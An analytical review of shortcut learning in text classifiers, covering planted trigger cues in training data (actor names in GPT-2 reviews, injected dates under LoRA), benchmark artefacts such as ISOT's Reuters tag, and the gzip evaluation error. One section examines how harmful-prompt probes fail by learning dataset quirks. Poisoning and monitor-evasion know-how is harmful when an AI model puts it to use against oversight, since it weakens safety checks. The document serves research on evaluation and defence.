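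Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured gradients during training on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Mentions of some demographic groups, which can come anywhere in a comment, are correlated with the label. For a standard classifier, the gradient from comments that fit the correlation quickly fell to almost nothing, while the gradient from exceptions started high and eventually faded too.

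A vanishing gradient by itself is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the gradient would also vanish if the model had learned to recognise toxicity properly. The shortcut explanation is more plausible because a standard classifier was right on 90.6% of comments overall but on only 53.3% in the group where it did worst.

How much a model relies on a cue depends on how well the cue predicts the label and how easily the model can detect it. In the invented dataset, the cue was easier to learn because it was more common. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the misleading feature was easier to learn when its numerical value was larger, because a small weight could then have a large effect. ISOT's Reuters tag is both predictive and easy to detect, since it is always the same string. Evidence that a report is true takes a different form in each story, and recognizing it may require knowledge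 of the world.

### Actor names planted in film reviews

A model can learn a cue from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive IMDB reviews and another's in negative ones. They shortened each review to about two sentences around a name, so the cue could be anywhere in the text and was usually not at the start. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the reviews, then tested it on about 10,000 others. Each test review came in three versions, with either the original name, the name planted in positive reviews or the name planted in negative ones.

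When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, which the researchers count as 72 reviews, the accuracies were:

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name that conflicted with the review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified essentially every review with a conflicting name. Planting names in 0.1% of the training reviews, or about 25, still had a clear effect. At that frequency, a conflicting name lowered accuracy by 4 points even when only 80% of the training reviews containing it had the matching label.

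The logistic model would not predict such a large effect from a feature in only 0.3% of texts, because the feature's gradient would be tiny. The difference may arise because the task was hard for GPT-2, which classified only 77% of reviews correctly when they had their original names. That left plenty of error for a name to reduce. A pretrained model can also already distinguish names, so it only has to learn which label goes with each one.

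Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They ran the model on a review with a planted name, replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a run on the same review with a random name, and measured how much the answer changed. The largest direct effects came from a few late-layer *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another. These heads copied information from the name to the position where the model gives its answer. An earlier component, mainly in the first layer, had converted the name into a form that the heads could use.

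To test this explanation, the researchers took positive reviews with a random name and inserted only the values that the "bad" actor's name would have produced along this route. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Switching off the heads reduced the average effect of a conflicting name from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point.

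The researchers conclude that the model determines the label prematurely. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of a name can't depend on the words after it. Any label information that the heads take from the name therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the review. A model that did this with a cue in the first three words would ignore nearly the whole text. The argument doesn't apply directly to BERT, which processes text in both directions.

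### One injected token

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied a cheaper form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class. At test time they put a date in all 25,000 texts, whatever their class:

| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
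|---|---|---|
| No injected dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 texts | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 texts | 512 | 24,488 |

A date therefore determined the answer for about 98% of texts. But this cue was perfect, because the researchers injected dates into texts of only one class. In a milder experiment, they injected tokens into only half of the texts in one class, though these tokens made up a tenth of each text's length. Here they measured reliance as accuracy on a test set with the same pattern of injections minus accuracy on clean texts. For their smallest model, with the fewest trainable weights, the gap on IMDB was 20.1 percentage points after 500 training steps and 5.3 after 30,000.

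They rightly conclude from this that longer training does not remove the problem, but a fall of nearly 15 points is large. The logistic model would also predict a fall, since the texts without the tokens keep producing errors that only other features can reduce. Model size does not fully prevent the problem either, as Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, still had a gap of 12.3 points.

### Shortcuts in prompted examples

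A model can also pick up a cue without any change to its weights. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave language models prompts with four labelled examples. They added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of the examples with one label, then to the end of test texts with the other label. On SST-2, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. The same prompts lowered its accuracy on unaltered test texts by only 3.6 points, so the drop was not simply the result of a confusing prompt.

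Gradient starvation can't explain this result, because few-shot prompting doesn't train the model. It works because the model uses patterns in the examples, and the added sentence is a pattern that fits all of them. In a test with eight examples, adding the sentence to one of them did more harm than adding it to four. A few-shot prompt built from ISOT articles would have the same weakness, because a handful of examples would be enough to pair the Reuters tag with the label "real". A zero-shot prompt would avoid this.

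Tang and colleagues also report that larger models depend more on such shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. With the added sentence, OPT-13B lost 33.7 points on SST-2 and the much smaller OPT-1.3B lost 21.8. On a set of product reviews, however, the smaller model lost more, 49.8 points against 34.6. All the models tested are far weaker than current ones, so the results are limited evidence of how today's models would behave.

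Later work on fine-tuned models does not show reliance on the cue increasing steadily with model size. In the milder LoRA experiment on IMDB, with the fewest trainable weights, the gap was 20.1 points for the smallest model and about 1 point for Llama-3-8B. The LoRA models had thousands of labelled texts to learn from, though, while Tang and colleagues' models had four.

### Does it matter that the cue comes first?

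*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that the start of a text can influence its embedding more than the rest does. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The researchers inserted meaningless filler at different points in documents and compared the embeddings before and after. Filler at the start reduced the similarity between the two embeddings by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end.

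Writers often put important information first, which could partly explain why earlier sentences contribute more to a document's embedding. To test this, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each document and estimated how much each one contributed. Earlier sentences still contributed more, but the correlation between position and contribution was only −0.08 to −0.13, depending on how the model encodes word order, so position explained less than 2% of the variation in contribution.

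They propose that the model relies on the cue because of truncation during training. Long texts lose their ends, so the early positions in the model's input are almost always filled, while later ones are often empty, and the model gets more practice with the early positions. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it, which they could have done, for example, by training a second model on texts cut from the front.

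Experiments that moved a planted cue give little reason to think that models learn an opening cue more readily:

| Experiment | Cue at start | Cue at end | Cue at random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on IMDB, fewest trainable weights (accuracy gap in points) | 11.64 | 11.54 | 11.66 |
| LoRA on IMDB, most trainable weights (accuracy gap in points) | 4.09 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| Examples in a prompt, SST-2 | Intermediate effect | Largest effect | Smallest effect |

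Mateos Salles and colleagues found almost no difference between positions, but Tang and colleagues found that a fixed position mattered more than a random one, and that the end mattered most. In a prompt, the end of the text is also closest to where the model must answer.

Truncation gives opening cues an advantage because a classifier always receives the first three words of an article, but it can't learn a cue from the last line if that line has been cut off.

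### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Most of the classifiers described so far are *discriminative*: they learn the probability of a label given a text. A *generative* classifier learns the probability of a text given each label. To classify a new text, it multiplies the text's probability under each label by how common that label is, then chooses the label with the highest result. Naive Bayes estimates the text's probability from word frequencies. Li and colleagues used a language model, trained from scratch to predict each comment word by word, starting from a token for its label.

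They argue that generative classifiers should rely less on shortcuts. A discriminative classifier has little left to learn once a cue gives it the right labels, but a generative one still has to predict all the other words. Their gradient measurements are consistent with this. The generative model's gradients stayed high throughout training, both for comments that fit the correlation between cue and label and for exceptions.

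Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had a language model rewrite SST-2 phrases in either youth slang or Shakespearean English, so the cue was spread through the whole phrase. In the training data, up to 90% of positive phrases were in slang and up to 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English, but in the test data the styles were random. When the training correlation was strongest, accuracy on the worst combination of style and sentiment was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative version of GPT-2.

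The two papers also disagree about CivilComments:

| Comparison on CivilComments | Discriminative: overall / worst group | Generative: overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main comparison | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |
| Li and colleagues, identical architecture | 91.4% / 35.7% | 79.8% / 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, medium size, from scratch | 91.7% / 43.3% | 89.7% / 27.1% |
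| Kasa and colleagues, pretrained | 93.0% / 44.8% | 88.3% / 32.8% |

Li and colleagues' second comparison is the best controlled of these, because only the training objective differs. Kasa and colleagues compared BERT with GPT-2, which differ in architecture and pretraining, and used a single random seed. They acknowledge these differences and base their main argument on simulated data, on which they trained two small networks of nearly equal size. The generative network did worse on this data too.

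Worst-group accuracy on this dataset may also partly reflect how often a model predicts "toxic". Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, a worst-group accuracy of zero and an F1 of 0.833, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. If 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic, labeling every comment non-toxic would produce exactly these scores. The model had probably learned nothing useful, so its zero is not evidence of a shortcut. Li and colleagues' generative model scored well below 88.6% overall, which suggests that it labeled many non-toxic comments toxic. That would raise its accuracy on groups of toxic comments even if it relied on the same cues. Comparing the models at the same rate of "toxic" predictions would help settle this, but neither paper reports such a comparison.

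Kasa and colleagues had more success with a hybrid that puts the label after the text and learns to predict both. At the largest size trained from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 42.2% for BERT. But the pretrained version did slightly worse than BERT, and Li and colleagues found no benefit from a very similar design when they kept the architecture the same.

Simulations by Li and colleagues help explain why the results vary. Their generative method made almost no use of the misleading feature when the genuine feature was very consistent within each class. When they made the genuine feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted tests. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on whichever feature is most consistent, and in a benchmark with a strong opening cue, that may well be the cue. The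 Reuters tag is about 2,500 times as common in ISOT's real articles as in its fake ones. In naive Bayes, the tag's presence would multiply the odds that an article is real by about 2,500, regardless of how much the model had learned about the other words.

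## How a shared cue hides differences between models

When two classifiers rely on the same cue, they give the same answers on most of the test set, and only the remaining items can show which is better. This narrows the gap between their scores. If only one of them receives the cue, the worse classifier can score higher.

### How much the gap shrinks

Suppose a cue leads both models to the right answer on a share s of the test items, and the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on the rest. Their overall accuracies are

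A₁ = s + (1 − s)a₁

A₂ = s + (1 − s)a₂

and subtracting one from the other gives

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − s)(a₁ − a₂)

If a shared cue gives two models the correct label on 90% of test items, and they get 80% and 60% of the other items right, they score 98% and 96% overall. A 20-point difference on those other items appears as a 2-point difference in the scores. An imperfect cue can also hide the difference. If it misleads both models on the same items, those errors lower both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

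A shared cue shrinks the gap between two models more than it shrinks the chance variation in that gap, so the difference becomes harder to detect. The table gives standard errors for the gap, which measure how much it would typically vary from one test set to another. They are calculated on the assumption that the two models' errors on the remaining items are independent.

| Test set | Accuracies | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
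|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, no cue | 80% and 60% | 20 points | 2.0 points | 10 |
| 1,000 items, cue settles 900 | 98% and 96% | 2 points | 0.63 points | 3.2 |
| Only the 100 items the cue does not settle | 80% and 60% | 20 points | 6.3 points | 3.2 |

The cue makes the gap between models ten times smaller but its standard error only about three times smaller. In general, if the cue settles a share s of the items, the gap measured in standard errors is multiplied by √(1 − s), the same effect as removing those items. This 1,000-item benchmark therefore distinguishes models no better than a 100-item benchmark without the cue.

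Here the better model still scores clearly higher because the true difference is so large. But if the models' accuracies on the rest were 80% and 75%, their scores would be 98% and 97.5%. That gap is less than one standard error, compared with 2.7 standard errors on 1,000 items without the cue. It would take 10,000 test items to bring the gap back to 2.7 standard errors.

A shared cue changes the ratio of two models' error rates less than it changes the gap between them. Error rates of 2% and 4% have the same ratio as 20% and 40%, so the ratio still shows that one model makes half as many errors. Wrong labels distort the ratio, though. If 1% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, true error rates of 2% and 4% will be measured as about 3% and 5%.

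In ISOT, an extreme case, the one-line rule that looks for the Reuters tag misclassifies about 178 of the 44,898 articles, or about 36 in a random fifth. Two models that classify all the other articles correctly can differ in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Such small gaps are a poor guide to which model is better, since Verma found that DistilBERT did at least as well as a linear model on a random split but its performance dropped more when the topics changed.

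Real models show a similar pattern. Gururangan and colleagues divided inference data into easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The three models they tested scored within about one point of each other on the easy items, but their scores spread over about three points on the hard ones.

The accuracy of a three-word classifier overstates s because it includes correct guesses. With two equally common classes, a classifier that uses the cue to label 80% of the items correctly and guesses the rest will score 90% on average.

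### When only one model receives the cue

Now suppose that the better model's software deletes the cue, for example by stripping datelines, while the weaker model still receives it. If the better model can get 80% of all items right from their content, it scores 80%, while the weaker model still scores 96% and ranks higher only because it received the cue. With these accuracies, the ranking reverses whenever s, the share of items whose label the cue determines, is more than half, because the weaker model's score of 0.6 + 0.4s is then above 0.8.

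Truncation can have the same effect, for example if it removes a website's closing notice from a transformer's input but not from a bag-of-words model's input.

The clearest measurements concern access to text in general, not to a cue. *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which give each word in a bag of words a weight, on a set of legal benchmarks, including two versions of one built from European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) cases and one built from US Supreme Court (SCOTUS) opinions. The ECtHR cases average about 1,660 words and the SCOTUS opinions about 6,860. The table gives F1 scores pooled over all labels, with ranges where a method has several versions or runs.

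| Dataset | SVM, whole text | BERT, first 512 tokens | BERT, text in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 64.0–68.6 | 61.9 | 70.2–71.2 |
| ECtHR (B) | 72.8–76.1 | 69.8 | 78.7–79.7 |
| SCOTUS | 78.1–78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3–70.9 |

On both versions of the ECtHR data, BERT does worse than every SVM when given only the opening, and better than every SVM when given up to 64 segments of 128 tokens. Someone who used BERT's default setting would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method suits these cases. On SCOTUS, the SVM beats BERT in both settings. The segments cover at most 8,192 tokens, so they still leave out the end of the longest opinions, but nobody has shown that this explains the SVM's whole lead.

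The SVMs also had more training data, because they learned from both the training and validation sets, while BERT used the validation set only to choose its settings. When Lin and colleagues retrained BERT on both sets, its score on a collection of EU laws rose from 70.8 to 75.6, passing the best SVM at 74.7. On SCOTUS it rose from 67.1 to 71.4, still well behind the best SVM.

### Trained and prompted models

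Training on a dataset also lets a model learn the dataset's cues. A zero-shot model hasn't had that training, but it can still use a cue that makes sense from general knowledge. For example, it may well treat "Reuters" as a reason to believe an article.

Recent comparisons find that trained models have an advantage on the dataset they were trained on. In the largest comparison, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. Jev had only a prompt based on each paper's label definitions. It matched or beat the original method on 4 of the 38 test sets where that method had learned from the dataset's labels, and on all 8 where the original method hadn't. Part of this contrast is probably because methods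 without labelled training data usually score lower, which makes them easier to beat.

Šuppa and Kopčan looked for the main reason behind each of Jev's 34 shortfalls. The most common reason, on 18 test sets, was an annotation convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. The label appears on 150 test posts, but Jev applied it by its literal meaning and assigned it to 85. A trained model can learn the annotators' meaning from examples. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found a clearer case in descriptions of violent attacks. A prompted Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 on bombings, about the same as fine-tuned models. On the leftover category "Unknown", three prompted models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned ones scored 0.61 and 0.65.

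Learning a convention is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to test agreement with its annotators. But a shortcut cue would produce the same pattern of results, because a model can learn either one from labelled examples but not from the label's name. Šuppa and Kopčan did not test for shortcut cues, and 11 of the shortfalls had other or unclear causes. When they added sentences stating the conventions to Jev's questions, scores rose by 2.5 points. This supports their explanation, but it is a small part of the 14.4 points that Jev gained when they optimised the questions using 500 labelled examples and a validation set. With the same labels, fine-tuning an open language model closed a median of 97% of the gap to the published methods. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to teach a model a convention, but Eshuijs and colleagues found with planted actor names that they can also teach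 it a cue.

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) classifies how people explain the causes of events. Models trained on its dataset averaged between 90% and 97%, with BERT at 97.33% and a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters at 97.32%. Leading prompted models scored 92% to 93.5%. A strong shared cue would produce scores this close, but so would a clear task with consistent labels. The linear model trailed the neural networks by about six points, so a cue in single words can't account for all of their success.

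A trained model's advantage over a prompted one also depends on the task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, while the fine-tuned models beat most of them on topic and genre, where the labels follow specific guidelines. The advantage may not carry over to new data. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses language models to grade answers, recommends prompting over fine-tuning when the only training data come from another domain. A more direct test for an opening cue would remove the first words from every text for both models and see whether the trained model's lead shrinks.

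### Simple methods that matched complex ones

Several well-known papers report that a simple method does about as well as a much more complex one. A shared cue could cause this result, but so could an easy task or a mistake in the evaluation.

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) tested fastText on the eight datasets built by Zhang and colleagues. The most accurate competitor on most of them was VDCNN, a neural network with up to 29 layers that reads text letter by letter.

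| Dataset | fastText with word pairs | VDCNN |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Sogou News | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| DBpedia | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Yelp, two classes | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Amazon, two classes | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Yelp, five classes | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Amazon, five classes | 60.2% | 63.0% |

fastText took between 1 and 10 seconds to go through the training data once on an ordinary processor, while the 29-layer network took between 51 minutes and 7 hours on a graphics card. The two methods differ most in accuracy on the five-class Amazon data, where neither is close to perfect.

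Easy tasks are the best explanation for most of these results. The topic of a news item is usually clear from a few of its words, and Joulin and colleagues themselves doubted that simple problems such as sentiment analysis were the right ones for evaluating deep networks. There is more reason to suspect a cue in Sogou News, because its labels come from web domains, but nobody in this comparison tested for one. BERT, another complex model, later did better than VDCNN, reaching 94.4% on AG News and 99.2% on DBpedia, according to *Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022). That is about 25% fewer errors than fastText on AG News and 43% fewer on DBpedia, although the figures come from different papers.

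On the legal benchmarks, the reason linear classifiers compare well with BERT varies by dataset. BERT did poorly on the ECtHR cases because of a set-up error that truncated the text. On short clauses from online terms of service, the best SVM scored 95.3 and BERT 95.4, but 89% of the clauses have no label. A program that always answered "no label" would therefore score about 89, which leaves little room for models to differ. On contract provisions, the best SVM scored 86.4 and BERT 87.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that word frequencies are informative enough in long documents, but these provisions average only 113 words, so the reason may instead be that their vocabulary is distinctive.

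They also tested 20 Newsgroups, where a shortcut is more plausible. They downloaded it with scikit-learn's default settings, which keep the headers, signatures and quoted text. An SVM scored 85.3 and BERT 85.6. Both models could use the senders' addresses, but the headers alone don't explain the similar scores. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) removed the headers and found that an SVM, at 80.1%, still performed about as well as neural networks. That version kept the signatures and quoted text, so other names and addresses could still have helped both kinds of model.

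**The gzip classifier.** Jiang and colleagues proposed a method that needs no training and uses gzip, a standard program for compressing files. Two similar texts share words and phrases, so compressing them together saves more space than compressing two unrelated ones. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, the distance between x and y is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

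where xy is the two texts joined together. For example, suppose that one text compresses to 100 bytes and another to 120. If the joined text takes 150 bytes, the distance is 50/120, or 0.42. If it takes 210, the distance is 0.92. The method finds the k training texts closest to a test text and chooses their most common label. In principle, a shared agency tag would bring two texts closer just as a shared subject would.

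Jiang and colleagues reported that gzip reached 93.7% accuracy on AG News, against BERT's 94.4%, and that it beat BERT on all five datasets in languages or scripts unlike BERT's training text. *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, the version published in 2023, repeats the claim about those five datasets.

The gzip scores were too high because of how the code handled ties. Jiang and colleagues used k = 2, so the two nearest texts often had different labels, and their code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Lior Sinai's blog post *gzip knn* (2023) recalculated the AG News results. Of the 7,600 test items, 6,003 had two neighbours with the correct label, and another 1,117 had one correct and one wrong. Counting all of these as correct gives an accuracy of 93.7%. Breaking the ties at random would get about half of the 1,117 right, which lowers the expected accuracy to 86.3%.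 That would move gzip from third to eleventh among the 14 methods in the original paper. A linear classifier on weighted word counts scored 92.1%.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, made the same correction on other datasets:

| Dataset | gzip, either neighbour counts | gzip, random tie-breaking | Trained bag of words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.889 | 0.838 |
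| Kirundi news | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.879 |
| Swahili news | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.853 | 0.868 |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 0.484 | 0.331 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Mean of seven datasets | 0.820 | 0.730 | 0.878 | 0.881 |

BERT outperforms the corrected gzip method on all three African-language datasets. The original claim also covered a Filipino dataset, but its training and test data appear to be identical, probably because of a loading error. The claim about Sogou News is the only one not checked here. Gzip's apparent success was therefore mostly due to evaluation error, and no shortcut is needed to explain it.

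In the last row, BERT and a trained bag of words also tie on average, but their scores differ by five or six points on some datasets. BERT does better on the English medical abstracts, while the bag of words does better on news in Kinyarwanda, a language absent from BERT's training data. Averaging hides these differences even without a shared cue.

### Detecting harmful prompts

Attempts to detect harmful requests to language models have a similar problem. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Because a probe can use whatever the model has computed about a prompt, some researchers hoped probes would detect harmful intent rather than just suspicious words.

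Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this idea on seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. They paired a set of harmful prompts with a set of benign ones, took each model's final-layer activations at the last token of every prompt, and trained an SVM to separate the two sets. The SVM was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair in every case.

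They then trained naive Bayes classifiers on the words and short phrases in the prompts, without any activations. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The harmful and benign prompts come from different collections, as the real and fake articles do in ISOT, so anything that distinguishes the collections also predicts the label. The test sets were also small. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each collection and held out a fifth, so each test set had at most 200 prompts. At that size, scores of 96% and 99% differ by only six prompts.

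To see whether the probes worked on other data, the researchers trained them on benign instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from one of two other collections, then tested them on three unseen collections. The ranges cover all seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | Dolly (all benign) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
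| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each unseen collection contains only one class, so each accuracy is either the share of benign prompts that the probe passed or the share of harmful prompts that it caught. A rule that called everything benign would score 100%, 0% and 0%, and the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions came close to that. Poor calibration might explain part of the failure. A probe could give harmful prompts higher scores than benign ones, but its threshold could be too high for the new data, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

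The form of the prompts is another possible explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on the first test and then pass nearly every harmful command as benign. Opening words such as "How can I" and "Write a" would be enough to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues did not train a classifier on the openings alone, so their study doesn't show how much of the information the openings contain.

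They did test the effect of phrasing in general. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "benign", but probes that had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original data labeled only 8% to 37% of them benign and the rest harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

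The cleaned prompts are good evidence that the probes reacted to something other than harm. The rephrased prompts are weaker evidence, because in the earlier test the probes also classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, including harmful ones. One control would be to rephrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes classified those as benign too, the high accuracy on the cleaned versions would only show that the probes no longer detected the style.

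Alarming words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". Probes on the first layer's activations were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, although the model has done little processing by then. This also suggests that surface features were enough to classify that data accurately.

The language models themselves did better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts. These public collections may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised the scores, but the gap is still large. Training the probes on two collections seems to have produced a detector for the differences between those collections, even though the underlying model could recognise harm.

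Naive Bayes and the probes may use different features even though they score about the same. A harmful prompt may contain a telltale word and also have a meaning that the model represents internally, so a classifier could identify it from either one. The cleaned prompts are therefore stronger evidence. Word counts also do worse than activations on some tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier on words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but 0.83 on sentiment, where a method that used activations reached 0.97.

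A more recent probe paper does not include the comparison that would settle the matter. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer neural network on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (plain requests only) | 0.997 | 0.985 | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 0.841 | 0.814 | 82.7% |
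| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 83.5% |

The same method makes far fewer errors on WildJailbreak than on the other two benchmarks. WildJailbreak may contain cues that the others lack, or its harmful requests may be more obvious, particularly since Khatri and colleagues left out the disguised ones. BeaverTails is also harder because its labels describe whether an answer is harmful, while the paper describes a probe that reads prompts. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain safety information in "linearly separable form", but a six-layer network can learn boundaries that are far from linear, so its success doesn't establish this.

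They trained no classifier on the text alone and did not test a probe from one benchmark on another. As a sensible minimum standard, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority baseline and a classifier that sees just the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applies this kind of check to probes for unsafe prompts. It compares them with the best of four baselines, which use single words, single words and word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. A classifier given only the first three words would be easy to add.

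## How rankings change when the cue stops working

A cue that two models share narrows the gap between their scores. If one relies on it more than the other, their ranking can reverse when the cue stops predicting the label. Verma's audit of the ISOT corpus contains a large reversal, although the cue that failed was probably not the Reuters tag.

### ISOT without the Reuters tag

On ISOT, the one-line rule that looks for the Reuters tag is right about 99.6% of the time. *The underlying data set is flawed*, a note by the user OliP on a public copy of the data, reports 99% for a similar rule.

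The rule looks for the tag anywhere in an article. The dateline usually puts the tag near the start, but not always in the first three words. In "WEST PALM BEACH, Fla. (Reuters) -", for example, it is the fifth word. A rule that checked only the first three words would therefore be less accurate, but Verma did not measure by how much.

Removing the tag hardly makes the corpus more difficult. Verma trained logistic regression, the linear classifier described earlier, on several versions of the data and measured F1 for the "fake" class:

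| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Without the Reuters tag | 0.9886 |
| Without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Without the tag or duplicates | 0.9814 |
| Also without the 100 strongest words | 0.9600 |
| Also without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.9263 |

Each article has a subject field that gives its category. For real articles the category is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and for fake ones it is one of six other values, such as "left-news". The field therefore determines the label exactly, and any model that receives it can get a perfect score without using the article's text.

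The other rows concern the text itself. Deleting the tag and the duplicates lowers F1 by 1.2 points. To find out whether a few other words explained the remaining performance, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights and removed the strongest from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 was still 0.926 after 1,000 deletions, compared with 0.63 for always answering "fake".

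The deletions had so little effect because the Reuters tag is only the most conspicuous of many traces that the two kinds of publisher leave on a text. Among the strongest words, "said" and the names of weekdays indicate a real article, because Reuters reporters routinely attribute statements and date events. "Video", "featured", "image" and "Getty" indicate a fake one, because the flagged websites embed videos and credit their pictures. A three-word test would detect the Reuters tag, but deleting the tag would leave most of the other traces in place.

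These clues are also easy to learn. With 543 training articles, 2% of the full training set, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.933. It did slightly better with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and word pairs than with one of 50,000.

Verma describes what remains as editorial style. Most of it probably is, but the 20 strongest words include "Obama", "Hillary" and "Republican", so the two classes differ in subject matter too. The deletions show that the information is spread over many words, but they can't rule out that some of those words bear on whether a story is true.

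### DistilBERT and the linear model change places

After removing the tag and the duplicates from all the articles, Verma trained models on some subjects and tested them on others. The training set combined Reuters reports on US politics with fake articles from the categories "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set combined Reuters world news with fake articles from "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east".

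DistilBERT was compared with a passive-aggressive classifier, the linear model with the best validation score on the random split. This classifier goes through the training texts one at a time and changes its weights only when it gets a text wrong or nearly wrong.

| Measure | Linear, random split | DistilBERT, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
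| F1 at the best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.9997 | 0.8887 | 0.8023 |
| Prior-matched F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |

On every measure, DistilBERT beats the other model on the random split but does worse on the new topics. Someone who chose between them by the usual benchmark score would pick the model that is worse on unfamiliar topics.

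The plain F1 scores exaggerate the change, because 46.1% of the articles in the random test set are fake but only 11.9% of those in the topic test set. *Prior-matched F1* corrects for this. The topic test set has about 1,312 fake articles and 9,712 real ones. To restore the original proportions, one keeps all the fake articles and draws

1,312 × (1 − 0.461) / 0.461 ≈ 1,534

real articles at random. Verma computed F1 on 20 such samples and averaged the results. For the linear model, this recovers most of the apparent loss. It finds 95% of the fake articles in the new topics and wrongly flags about 5.5% of the real ones, which gives a low F1 mainly because real articles are so numerous there.

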